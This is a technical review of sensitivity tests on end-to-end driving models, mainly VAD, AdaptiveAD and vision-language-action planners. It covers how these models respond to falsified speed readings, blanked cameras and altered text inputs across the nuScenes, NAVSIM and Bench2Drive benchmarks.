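# How end-to-end driving models respond to changes in background scene, GPS, navigation commands, speed and LiDAR

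## What the models receive and how sensitivity is measured

An end-to-end driving model, or policy, is a learned system that maps sensor data directly to a planned path or to steering, throttle and brake. The conventional alternative is a modular pipeline, in which separate programs detect objects, locate the car, plan its path and control it, and engineers specify what each program passes to the next. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) compares the two. With a pipeline, an engineer can trace a bad manoeuvre to the module at fault, but the planner never receives information that the interfaces leave out. An end-to-end network can pick up cues nobody thought to define, such as the headlights of a hidden car reflecting off other objects at night. But it has few intermediate outputs, so it is hard to find out why it steered as it did. Researchers therefore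 test these models by changing one input, holding the rest fixed, and comparing the resulting paths.

End-to-end driving dates back to 1988, when a small network called ALVINN steered using a camera and a laser range finder. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that several leading systems now keep recognisable stages but train them all together to improve the final plan. UniAD and VAD, two camera-based models used in many experiments, are built this way.

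### From camera frames to steering

TransFuser, a model for the driving simulator CARLA, makes each prediction from camera images, LiDAR, speed and a target point, which together cover all the usual inputs. *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps in making a prediction.

Three cameras face forward, 60° left and 60° right. The software crops their frames and joins them into one 704 × 160 pixel strip that spans 132°. It sorts the LiDAR points into a 256 × 256 grid seen from above, with cells 12.5 cm wide, covering 32 m ahead of the car and 16 m to either side. One layer of the grid holds points at or below ground level, and another holds points above it. A third layer marks the target point, which a route planner supplies as GPS coordinates and the software converts to a position relative to the car. Successive target points are sometimes hundreds of metres apart.

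One network then processes the image strip and another the grid. Between them, at several resolutions, sit transformers, which let every patch of the image exchange information with every patch of the grid. The car's speed enters here too, as a learned vector. Each branch ends in a list of 512 numbers, and the model adds the two lists. From the sum, a small recurrent network produces four waypoints one after another, starting at the car's own position, (0, 0), and predicting a displacement each time:

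$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \delta w_t, \qquad t = 1,\dots,4$$

This last network receives the target point's coordinates a second time so that they can affect the waypoints more directly than through the image and grid branches. Two PID controllers (feedback rules that keep correcting the gap between a desired and an actual value) then use the spacing of the waypoints to set throttle and brake, and their direction to set steering.

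Other models combine their inputs at different stages. Chen and colleagues distinguish early fusion, which merges the raw inputs before a shared network; middle fusion, which merges processed features, as TransFuser does; and late fusion, which merges the results of separate networks. Many models don't use LiDAR.

Many models also take a navigation command in place of a target point, and it matters where that command comes from. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a human driver gave the commands by pressing buttons on the steering wheel while recording. Most planners tested on the nuScenes recordings get a command that software derives afterwards from the endpoint of the human's path. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), this gives the planner part of the answer as input. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that in CARLA,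 the command and the target point come from the same point on the route. Shifting that point also shifts the command, so a test of the command alone must first separate it from the target point.

"Ego status" is a loose term in this literature. It always includes the car's speed and usually its acceleration, and in NAVSIM it also includes the navigation command.

### Why training can settle on the wrong cue

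Most of these models learn by imitation. Training presents a recorded moment, compares the network's waypoints with those the expert followed, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. For TransFuser the main part of that difference is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{4} \lVert w_t - w_t^{\text{expert}} \rVert_1$$

that is, the absolute errors in both coordinates, added up. Nothing in the sum depends on how the network arrived at its waypoints.

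In recorded driving, any one of several inputs is usually enough to predict what the driver does. A driver braking for a red light takes a few seconds to stop, and the motion sensors register the slowing for most of that time. Similarly, a car halfway round a corner is already rotating. Suppose one network, *f*, works from the traffic light and another, *g*, works from the car's own motion, and both give the same waypoints on every recorded frame. Then *f*, *g* and any blend αf + (1 − α)g have the same loss, so the data give no basis for preferring one. Training probably favors the car's motion because speed is one clean number, while a red light is a few pixels among the 112,640 in TransFuser's image strip. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that training converged very rapidly once they fed ego status to their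 planner.

The two networks' outputs differ only when the driver's behaviour changes. When a light turns green, for example, the car's speed is still zero, but the right plan is to go. Such frames are rare. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where holding the current speed and heading is mostly good enough.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, showed that because of this a model with more information can perform worse. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) retells the standard illustration. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and a model that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. Its training error is low, but once it drives alone nobody presses the pedal first. The everyday version is the inertia problem, which *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous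 Driving* (2019) identified: low speed goes with not accelerating in the data, so the trained model stops too often and has trouble setting off again. Chitta and colleagues worked around it by hand. If TransFuser's car has not moved for 55 seconds, the controller makes it creep forward at 4 m/s for 1.5 seconds, unless the LiDAR detects something just ahead.

More data may not stop a model from copying its input. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes a case in which the input already contains part of the correct output. Copying is then the exact solution of the imitation problem, however large the dataset. The paper also mentions a dissenting view that the cause is covariate shift, in which the model's own errors carry it into situations the expert never recorded. A test on fixed recordings cannot produce covariate shift, because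 the model's outputs don't affect its later inputs, but it can reveal dependence on the wrong cue.

Speed is still a useful input, because a car travelling at 15 m/s will be about 7 m further on in half a second, almost regardless of what the cameras show. It becomes a problem if the model also uses speed to make decisions that should depend only on the scene, such as whether to stop.

### The benchmarks

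Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) released *nuScenes*, a dataset of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded from a car with six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR. They built it for detecting and tracking objects, and it has no official planning test. Researchers usually test planners open-loop, comparing six predicted waypoints at half-second steps with the recording.

NAVSIM also uses recorded data, with 120 hours of driving captured by eight cameras and a merged LiDAR cloud. It excludes scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed and heading, as well as scenes in which the human driver scored badly. This filtering lowered the constant-motion baseline's score from 79% to 22%, while the human score rose from 91% to 95%. A model plans once per scene, four seconds ahead, and a simulated car then follows that plan while all other traffic replays its recorded motion. The test is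 open-loop because the model never sees the consequences of its plan, although some authors call it pseudo-closed-loop.

CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) is an open-source simulator in which the experimenter chooses the sensors and the weather. Each action the model takes changes the next frame, so tests in CARLA are closed-loop. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) created Bench2Drive because open-loop replay could not fully reflect driving performance. It consists of 220 CARLA routes, each about 150 m long and built around one safety-critical situation. For example, AD-MLP, a network that receives no images, matched the best open-loop L2 errors on nuScenes, but its closed-loop driving score on Bench2Drive is 18.05, against 42.35 for VAD.

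### The scores

L2 error at a horizon of *T* seconds, averaged over *N* recorded moments, is

$$\text{L2@}T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{w}_{n,T} - w_{n,T} \rVert_2$$

where ŵ is the predicted position and *w* the one the human reached; *MomWorld* (2026) gives it in this form. Papers on nuScenes then average the values at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, but they do so under two conventions, which *MOVER* (2026) spells out. One takes the error at each horizon only. The other averages all steps up to each horizon, which gives the six half-second steps weights of 11, 11, 5, 5, 2 and 2 out of 36 and so favours the near future. Take a plan whose error grows evenly from 0.1 m at the first step to 0.6 m at the sixth. The first convention yields 0.40 m and the second 0.25 m, for the same plan.

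NAVSIM's PDMS judges the plan by its simulated outcome:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is 0 after an at-fault collision with another road user, 0.5 after hitting a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 0 if the car comes too close to a collision, and C measures comfort. The benchmark scores each scene and then averages the scores, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to the average of each term instead. If a model hits a car in one of two scenes and leaves the road in the other, its average score is 0, but averaging NC and DAC first could give as much as 0.25. A later version, EPDMS, adds terms for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping.

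The driving score in CARLA multiplies the percentage of route *i* completed, *Rᵢ*, by a penalty factor for every infraction, and averages over routes:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6. Rules on slow driving vary and affect the score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Hydra-NeXt scores of 65.89 under one protocol and 73.86 under another. The paper also compares rankings across published results and finds that PDMS correlates strongly with the driving score (rank correlation 0.90, eight models), while L2 error correlates only weakly (−0.36, seven models).

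A closed-loop score depends on both the model and its controller. Bench2Drive's default controller can ignore the steering implied by the model's waypoints and steer toward the target point instead. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed (52.37 to 52.49). Sensitivity to the target point measured under the default controller may therefore come partly from the controller.

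### Four ways to change an input

Removal takes an input away at test time. If the plan hardly changes, the model did not need that input in those scenes, as when VAD planned almost normally with blank cameras. A large change is harder to interpret, since the network may have relied on the input or may just be reacting to an input unlike those in its training data. A trained network also needs some value for every input, so a removed input has to be replaced with a black image or a row of zeros. For speed, zero is a valid reading that means the car is standing still, so setting it to zero falsifies the input rather than removing it. When Li and colleagues did this to VAD, the model planned to stay almost where it was.

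Degradation adds noise, fog or position error to an input. It resembles faults that occur on the road, and the experimenter can increase its severity and plot the model's response. But a flat response is ambiguous, because the model may extract what it needs from a poor signal or may not use the signal at all. Removing the input completely helps to distinguish these two cases.

Falsifying an input is the most precise of the test-time changes because the experimenter can predict the direction of the effect. If a model relies on the speed reading, halving the reading should shorten the path. However, falsification makes inputs conflict in combinations that never occurred in training, and the input that determines the output in such a conflict may not have the same influence when all inputs agree. Following a false value is also not always a fault. If the command is changed from right to left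 at a junction where a left turn is possible, nothing in the model's inputs shows that the route goes right.

A retraining ablation measures how much an input adds to what a network can learn from its other inputs. Chitta and colleagues, for example, trained a second TransFuser with a fixed grid of coordinates in place of the LiDAR data. Comparing the two models does not show how much the original relies on LiDAR. The second network could learn to use other inputs instead during training, so the original may rely heavily on LiDAR even if the second performs just as well.

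### Plan shift and error change

After any test-time change there are two distances to measure. Let ŵ be the original plan, ŵ′ the plan after the change and *w* the human path, each with *T* waypoints. The plan shift *S* and the error change Δ*E* are

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{w}'_t - \hat{w}_t \rVert_2, \qquad \Delta E = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( \lVert \hat{w}'_t - w_t \rVert_2 - \lVert \hat{w}_t - w_t \rVert_2 \big)$$

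If the human drove down the middle of the lane, and the change moves the plan from 1 m left of that path to 1 m right of it, the error is 1 m both times. The error change Δ*E* is therefore zero, even though the plan has moved 2 m. By the triangle inequality, the size of the error change can never exceed the plan shift, but it can be much smaller. Averaging over scenes widens this gap further, because improvements in some scenes cancel losses in others. Plan shift is therefore the measure of sensitivity, and error change shows whether the plan moved closer to what the human did.

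*WorldLens* (2025) uses plan shift on its own. It feeds UniAD real nuScenes video and a generated version of the same scene, then measures how faithful the generated video is by the distance between the two plans. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) reports both plan shift and average error for Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model that plans 64 waypoints over 6.4 seconds. Cutting image brightness to 40% raised the average error by only 0.05 m, from a base of 2.00 m, yet 51.7% of the plans moved by more than 5 m. That threshold is less severe than it sounds because it applies to a single norm over the whole path; spread evenly over 64 waypoints, 5 m is about 0.63 m per waypoint. Very mild noise, which left the average error practically unchanged, also pushed 18.8% of plans past the same threshold. Some of this movement may be chance because the model samples its output, and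 even with a fixed random seed, a tiny change in the image can change a sampled word and therefore the path.

Other scores can be misleading in the same way as L2 error. When VAD's speed input was set to zero, the share of its plans that crossed a road edge fell from 2.47% to 1.23%, because a car that plans to stay still rarely crosses one.

A model's path should change only when the experimenter changes something that matters for driving. New paint on a building should leave the path unchanged, while a pedestrian stepping off the kerb should shorten it. Tests of steadiness alone are not enough, because a model that produced the same path for every image would pass them all. For some changes, the right response is uncertain. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that part of the moderate rise in error under degraded images could be appropriate caution, since a driver who sees less has reason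 to slow down. The human driver in the recording saw the road clearly and had no such reason.

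## False speed and blank cameras on nuScenes

The first sign that planners on nuScenes might not need their cameras came from AD-MLP, a plain network with two hidden layers and no camera input. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*. It takes 21 numbers as input: twelve for the car's position and heading at four recent moments, six for its speed and acceleration (including rotation), and three for the navigation command. Its average L2 error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, which used six cameras.

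Zhai and colleagues added the inputs in stages. Past positions alone gave an error of 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, adding speed to 0.35 m, and adding the command to 0.29 m. The command helps because it reflects the human driver's path. It is set to left or right when that path moves more than 2 m to that side within the next three seconds. AD-MLP collided more often than VAD (0.19% against 0.14%), but the difference is two or three cases in 4,819.

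The past positions came from a human driver and might reveal part of the answer, so Li and colleagues removed them and called the resulting model Ego-MLP. It uses only speed, acceleration, yaw angle and the navigation command. Its error was 0.35 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD under the same scoring code. Both models receive the command, so it gave neither an advantage, but the 0.35 m can't be attributed to speed alone.

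### The VAD test

VAD and Ego-MLP have equal scores but may plan differently, since VAD could have reached 0.37 m by using its camera images of the road. To test this, Li and colleagues took the released VAD model, which feeds ego status directly to its planner, and either corrupted the camera images or altered the speed reading, without retraining the model.

They also introduced the curb collision rate, which is the share of plans that touch a road boundary. The scoring code draws these boundaries on a grid of 10 cm cells. Some of the boundaries marked in nuScenes can be driven over, so even a human driver's path may sometimes count as a failure. The first three scores in the table average the results at horizons of 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The detection score is the nuScenes measure of how well a model finds and locates objects.

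| Change to VAD's input | L2 error (m) | Collisions (%) | Curb collisions (%) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 | 45.5 |
| Glare | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.63 | 41.7 |
| Snow | 0.45 | 0.32 | 2.82 | 36.1 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.78 | 34.3 |
| Rain | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.89 | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 | 0.0 |
| Speed × 0.5 | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 | 45.5 |
| Speed × 1.5 | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 | 45.5 |
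| Speed × 0 | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 | 45.5 |
| Speed = 100 m/s | 208 | 9.38 | 27.0 | 45.5 |

With blank images, VAD detected nothing and failed to map the lanes, yet its average L2 error rose by only 9 cm. Glare barely affected detection but still raised the error by 7 cm. Halving the speed reading, with unaltered images, raised it by 2.82 m.

The cameras matter more in the collision results. At the three-second horizon, blanking the images raised the collision rate from 0.67% to 1.21% and the curb collision rate from 5.06% to 7.73%. Li and colleagues scored 5,119 moments, so about 137 more plans touched a road edge. Many of these were probably at bends and junctions, where speed does not indicate the shape of the road.

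When VAD was given a false speed of zero, its curb collision rate halved only because it planned to stay almost still. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the score. The ordinary collision rate did reflect the failure, rising to 7.98% on average and 16.18% at three seconds, because a following car keeps to its recorded path and hits the stopped car.

L2 error is the same for a plan that ends 3 m short as for one that ends 3 m too far ahead, so it can miss differences in collision risk. Speed readings of half and one and a half times the true value produced nearly the same L2 error, but the higher reading caused almost twice as many collisions and two and a half times as many curb collisions.

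### Why speed is enough on nuScenes

Li and colleagues blame both the data and the way models are scored. Because 73.9% of the driving is straight ahead, even a rule that continues straight at the current speed had an L2 error of only 0.83 m. UniAD and VAD, which each use six cameras, had larger errors of 1.03 m and 1.25 m when trained without any ego status. But the rule led to curb collisions more often, at a rate of 8.62%, compared with 1.93% for UniAD and 3.82% for VAD.

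A planner can appear to work from cameras alone while still getting the car's speed through its image encoder. UniAD's released version does not pass ego status directly to its planner, but its encoder, BEVFormer, does so indirectly. BEVFormer converts the camera images into a grid of features seen from above and adds ego status to that grid before the planner uses it. Removing ego status from the encoder raised UniAD's error from 0.66 to 1.03 m and VAD's from 0.72 to 1.25 m. The removal hardly affected object detection, which may be why earlier papers overlooked this input.

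To see what a planner learns from images when it also receives the car's speed, Li and colleagues built BEV-Planner, a simple model trained only on the human driver's path, without labelled objects or maps. Its L2 error was 0.55 m without ego status and 0.35 m with it. The latter matched Ego-MLP's error, so the cameras had added no measurable improvement in L2. In the feature grids, the strongest activity lay ahead of the car without ego status, but close around the car and often behind it when ego status was included. Pictures of network activity are weak evidence, but here they agree with the scores.

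Training BEV-Planner to map the lanes raised its L2 error from 0.55 to 0.96 m but reduced curb collisions from 4.26% to 2.60%. Collisions with other road users fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. Because turns make up only 13% of the evaluation set, the average collision rate rose too. The version trained to map lanes therefore scores worse on both L2 error and average collision rate, even though it handles turns better.

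*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found L2 similarly unresponsive. It tested another planner, SparseDrive, by hiding road users that could not physically affect the car. SparseDrive's L2 scores on nuScenes changed by less than 0.1 m, even though in single frames one such road user could displace the plan as much as a relevant one.

### Comparing a missing input with a false one

Li and colleagues concluded that ego status dominates VAD's planning, but their comparison is uneven because they compared removing the images with falsifying the speed. The camera equivalent of a halved speed would be a sharp picture of a different road, which they did not test. However, their published numbers allow a fairer comparison.

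Start with what the false speed did. Suppose the human drives at a constant speed *v* and the plan stays put. The errors at the six half-second steps are then 0.5*v*, 1*v* and so on up to 3*v*. Averaging all steps up to each horizon gives 0.75*v*, 1.25*v* and 1.75*v*, with a mean of 1.25*v*. VAD's errors at zero speed were 3.81, 6.19 and 8.48 m, which fit this pattern for a *v* of about 5 m/s. If the length of VAD's path were strictly proportional to the speed reading, multiplying the reading by *k* would give an error of

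$$E(k) \approx 1.25\,v\,\lvert 1-k \rvert = 6.16\,\lvert 1-k \rvert \ \text{m}$$

For *k* = 0.5 and *k* = 1.5 this predicts an error of 3.08 m, and the measured errors were 3.19 and 3.20 m. VAD's path therefore scaled almost exactly with the speed reading, as if the model multiplied speed by time and made little use of the motion visible between camera frames.

That alone doesn't prove that VAD neglects the scene, because a planner that knew the road perfectly but had no other source for its speed would make the same 3 m error on an empty street.

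Li and colleagues reported the plans' errors, not how far each change shifted the plans. By the triangle inequality, though, the average shift must lie between the difference and the sum of the errors with and without the change. That gives 0.09 to 0.83 m for blank images and 2.82 to 3.56 m for halved speed, so halving the speed moved VAD's plans at least 3.4 times as far, on average, as blanking all six cameras. By the formula above, a speed error of about 1.5% to 13% would shift the plans as far as blanking the cameras did.

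The third comparison is between removing ego status and removing camera images. Li and colleagues also blanked the cameras of the VAD they had trained without ego status, which gives four average L2 errors.

| | Camera images | Blank images |
|---|---|---|
| VAD with ego status | 0.37 m | 0.46 m |
| VAD trained without ego status | 1.25 m | 4.33 m |

Images reduce planning error by 0.09 m in the model with ego status and by 3.08 m in the model without it. Likewise, ego status reduces the error by 0.88 m when there are images and by 3.87 m when there are none. The two inputs largely duplicate each other, since successive frames also show how fast the car is moving. A network can therefore learn to plan from images, but this was largely unnecessary for VAD with ego status.

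The bottom right figure also shows that false information can be worse than missing information. With only the command, and neither images nor ego status, VAD's error was 4.33 m. The other VAD had images but a speed reading of zero, and its error was 6.16 m. Halving the speed instead gave an error of 3.19 m, lower than with neither images nor ego status, because half the true speed is still a clue to the true speed.

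For VAD, zeroing the speed added about 64 times as much error as blanking the images (5.79 m against 0.09 m), while training without ego status added about ten times as much (0.88 m). For BEV-Planner, training without ego status added only 0.20 m. Speed still matters more than the cameras, as Li and colleagues concluded, but by a much smaller margin than the false readings suggest. The ratio of ten probably understates VAD's reliance on speed, because the model trained without ego status could adapt to the missing input, while the model given blank images could not.

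Averages can mislead here as well. When the VAD without ego status lost its cameras, its curb collision rate stayed at 3.8%. In turns the rate had nearly doubled, from 9.13% to 17.6%, while on straight roads it fell from 3.05% to 1.69%, because the blind model mostly planned short, straight paths. (The paper's table has these two headings the wrong way round, as its text and the share of turns make clear.)

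The best evidence that VAD gave the scene too little weight is the test that raised the speed reading by half. The cameras were working, and object detection was as good as before. At the typical speed in these recordings, the false reading is about 7.5 m/s, from which a car can stop comfortably within three seconds. A planner could have used the false speed and still shortened its path when a vehicle or a road edge lay ahead. Instead, VAD's collision rate rose ninefold, from 0.33% to 3.08%, and its curb collisions nearly tripled.

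### AdaptiveAD and the same test on three benchmarks

Li and colleagues mostly blame nuScenes and its scores, while Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, blame the architecture. In their view, adding ego status to the feature grid early lets the planner plan without relying on the scene. Their model, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. One plans from the scene, using a grid that excludes ego status, and the other plans mainly from the car's own motion. A final module weighs the two according to the scene and produces the path.

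They then repeated the false-speed test on their own copy of VAD and on AdaptiveAD, and extended it to NAVSIM and to closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive. In each cell below, the VAD result comes first and the AdaptiveAD result second.

| Speed reading | nuScenes L2 (m) | NAVSIM PDMS | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.61 / 0.47 | 81.2 / 86.4 | 44.35 / 49.47 |
| × 0.5 | 3.05 / 2.41 | 78.5 / 84.6 | 41.22 / 45.81 |
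| × 1.5 | 3.22 / 2.74 | 67.9 / 76.6 | 22.78 / 29.88 |
| × 0 | 5.54 / 4.08 | 51.5 / 61.4 | 14.63 / 19.91 |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 / 5.06 | 22.1 / 30.7 | 6.14 / 9.42 |

The nuScenes column confirms the earlier result on a separately trained VAD, but a speed reading of 100 m/s led to an error of 15 m here, compared with 208 m in Li and colleagues' test. Speed probably reaches the planner less directly in this copy, since Tang and colleagues say it enters through the feature grid.

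Tang and colleagues' table supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that AdaptiveAD relies much less on ego status. On nuScenes, setting the speed to zero added 3.61 m to AdaptiveAD's error and 4.93 m to VAD's, so the effect was about a quarter smaller for AdaptiveAD. Halving the speed multiplied both models' errors by five. On NAVSIM, AdaptiveAD lost fewer points at every false speed, for example 25.0 against 29.7 at zero. On Bench2Drive, the two models lost almost the same at zero speed (29.6 and 29.7 points), and AdaptiveAD lost slightly more at half speed. Most of AdaptiveAD's advantage on Bench2Drive comes from the five-point lead it already had with the correct speed.

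During training, the scene branch learns to imitate some features of the branch that receives ego status, because without the car's motion its picture of moving objects blurs. Tang and colleagues admit that this could leak ego status into the scene branch. They argue from the design that the amount is negligible, because the imitation concentrates on other road users and the planner attends mainly to the road ahead.

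The same false speed reading affected scores very differently on the two benchmarks. Halving the speed made VAD's L2 error five times larger on nuScenes but lowered its NAVSIM score (PDMS) by only 2.7 points, from 81.2. PDMS does not measure whether the car kept pace with the human driver. A shorter path is less likely to hit something or leave the road, and it loses points mainly through the progress term, which has a weight of 5/12. Even so, 2.7 points is a small loss, since it could have reached 17 points if VAD's progress had fallen from 80% to 40% of what was possible. The total score is consistent with two explanations: either VAD's paths shrank by much less than half, or the shorter paths avoided some collisions and road departures that had previously scored zero.

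In closed-loop driving, the error would compound if a model planned its speed in proportion to the speed reading. A car travelling at 8 m/s with a halved reading would plan for 4 m/s and slow down. The reading would then be 2 m/s, and the car would soon stop. VAD's driving score on Bench2Drive fell only from 44.35 to 41.22, and a car that kept stopping would almost certainly have scored lower. If the false reading was present at every step, the VAD trained for Bench2Drive must have taken its target speed partly from something other than the speed input.

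The training data may be the reason. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), Bench2Drive's creators attributed AD-MLP's failure on their benchmark to the benchmark's smaller share of straight driving. In such data, current speed is less useful for predicting the next few seconds, so models benefit more from learning to use the cameras. Even so, VAD lost almost half its driving score when the speed reading was one and a half times the true speed.

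### Retraining without ego status

All these tests gave a false speed to an already trained model. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead trained new models without speed as an input. They used ReCogDrive, a vision-language-action model that plans from a single front camera image, ego status and the navigation command, and they treat the last two as separate inputs. They trained each version three times with different random seeds and scored it on 12,146 NAVSIM scenes.

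The full model scored 86.83 PDMS. Without ego status it scored 86.20, a loss of 0.63 points (95% interval 0.36 to 0.91). Without the command it scored 86.62, a loss of 0.20 points that could be due to chance, since its interval just includes zero. These intervals account for the choice of scenes but not for differences between training runs. Among related models in the same study, changing only the seed gave a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

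The 0.63 does not necessarily contradict the 29.7 points that VAD lost on NAVSIM with a speed of zero. A retraining ablation does not measure how closely a finished model follows an input, so the same model could lose little when retrained without an input and a great deal when given a false value for it. VAD came close to this pattern on nuScenes, with 0.88 m when trained without ego status and 5.79 m when its speed was set to zero.

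The difference in scoring widens the gap. L2 penalises a plan for every metre it is ahead of or behind the human driver, so a model with only a rough idea of the car's speed scores worse. Under PDMS, a plan can score well at a range of speeds as long as the car stays safe and makes progress, and VAD's small loss at half speed shows how wide that range can be. NAVSIM's filtering also removes the scenes where ego status would help most.

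Two aspects of the experiment may have reduced the loss further. First, Fu and colleagues retrained only the planner, on image features stored in advance from a frozen vision-language model, so the planner could still use any information they contained about the car's motion. Second, Tang and colleagues falsified the speed in VAD, while Fu and colleagues retrained ReCogDrive, whose planner depends heavily on its visual features (averaging them into one at test time lowered its score by 22.8 points).

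Ego status did prove useful as a backup. When Fu and colleagues blurred the camera images, the models trained without ego status lost 0.61 points more than the full models. Removing ego status to make a network rely on its cameras therefore makes it more vulnerable to poor images.

Depending on its architecture, a model can perform better with images alone than with ego status alone, even on nuScenes. *PixelPilot* (2026) reports an error of 0.71 m for its vision-language-action model with images only and 0.90 m with ego status only, while two comparable models, OmniDrive and Impromptu-VLA, did far better with ego status only.

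The effect of ego status also depends on how the planner is trained. *DriveMLP* (2026) compares planners with and without ego status on nuPlan, a benchmark in which the planner drives in simulation while other traffic replays its recorded motion. Adding ego status lowered the score of a transformer trained by imitation from 61.25 to 54.76, and that of a simpler network trained the same way from 54.90 to 53.64. When the simpler network was trained by reinforcement learning, which lets it drive in simulation and rewards good outcomes, adding ego status raised its score from 78.79 to 90.38. *DriveMLP* tentatively explains that a planner trained by imitation picks up accidental links between the car's motion and the driver's next action, whereas one that practises driving learns what its speed allows it to do.

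## Removing or replacing the images in vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a network trained on images and text, then trained further to drive. It outputs a path and often a written explanation. An encoder cuts each camera image into patches and converts them into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The car's speed, past positions and route usually go into the same token sequence, often as text. Because the base network could describe a street scene before it learned to drive, VLAs might depend more on their cameras than VAD does. VAD's average error rose only 9 cm when Li and colleagues blanked its images.

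### Motion and route supplied as text

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of the same VLA with and without images. For each of about 50,000 recorded moments from nuPlan, they assembled images from eight cameras, a text prompt, a passage of reasoning and the human driver's path over the next three seconds. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning with access to the human driver's path. The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose vision-language model, on variants of this data that each left something out.

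The text prompt includes the car's current velocity, its position and velocity one, two and three seconds earlier, the lane's speed limit and the next point on the route. It leaves out traffic lights, other road users and lane edges. The table shows results at a three-second horizon on 2,800 nuPlan scenarios. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and position error is the average distance from the human path.

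| What the model was trained with | Position error (m) | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, text and reasoning | 0.33 | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15 |
| Images and text | 0.33 | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55 |
| Text only | 0.32 | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45 |
| Images, reasoning and text without past motion | 0.78 | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09 |
| Images and reasoning, with no motion or route text | 2.26 | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58 |

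The model trained without images planned as well as the others. With a second base model, LLaVA-1.6, the text-only version scored slightly higher than the full version. In the group of harder scenes, which includes turns and lane changes, the two Qwen models also had similar open-loop scores, 91.53 for the text-only model and 91.31 for the full model.

These ablations retrain the model, so they show that a model can do without images on this benchmark. To find out whether the full model used its images, Song and colleagues replaced them at test time with pictures of a contradictory scene. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.36 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.27. Cropping the correct images and adding noise lowered the scores slightly more, to 91.86 and 90.79.

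In one example prompt that Song and colleagues publish, the text alone is enough to estimate roughly where the car will go. The car is moving at 3.7 m/s and has turned about 20° to the left over the past three seconds. If it kept that speed and rate of turn for another three seconds, it would end up about 11.0 m ahead and 1.7 m to the left. The human driver ended up 9.8 m ahead and 1.9 m to the left. The estimate is therefore off by about 1.2 m, compared with an average endpoint error of about 1.0 m for the trained models.

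The drop in the last row is weaker evidence of reliance on text than it looks. The images all come from a single moment, so they don't show how fast the car is going, and even a model that planned carefully from the scene would go wrong without a speed. Song and colleagues also didn't train a version with neither images nor text, so the table can't show how much the images contributed when the text was missing.

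Three seconds is also little time for a model without images to make a serious driving error. In scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the text-only model scored 95.06 in closed-loop testing and the full model scored 95.27. The scores are probably this close because the car was already slow or stationary when the scene began, which the model could tell from the text.

### False motion readings

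In 300 scenarios, Song and colleagues also falsified the text by adding a small sideways velocity to the car's reported motion, then measured how far the planned endpoint moved. They tested a version of the model that they had trained further by reinforcement learning, with rewards for accurate paths and properly formatted reasoning. A sideways velocity of 2% of the car's speed moved the endpoint by 0.55 m, as far as that velocity would carry the car. At 10%, the endpoint moved by 5.89 m, over twice as far as the added velocity would carry the car.

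Some response is reasonable because the stated velocity is the most recent information about the car's motion, although the prompt also lists earlier positions and velocities. But a response twice the size of the change is too large. GPT-4o, a much larger model with no training on this task, also responded too strongly, though less so (2.55 m, or 1.35 times the expected distance).

Video shows motion, so a model that receives several frames could check a false speed against them. Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026), in *Speed in the Blind Spot*, tested this with ten general-purpose vision-language models on nuScenes. They asked each model to classify the car's current speed, and the speed it should drive at in the next few seconds, as stopped, slow or moderate. Nine models received up to five frames covering two seconds, and the tenth accepted only one. Some prompts also stated the car's speed.

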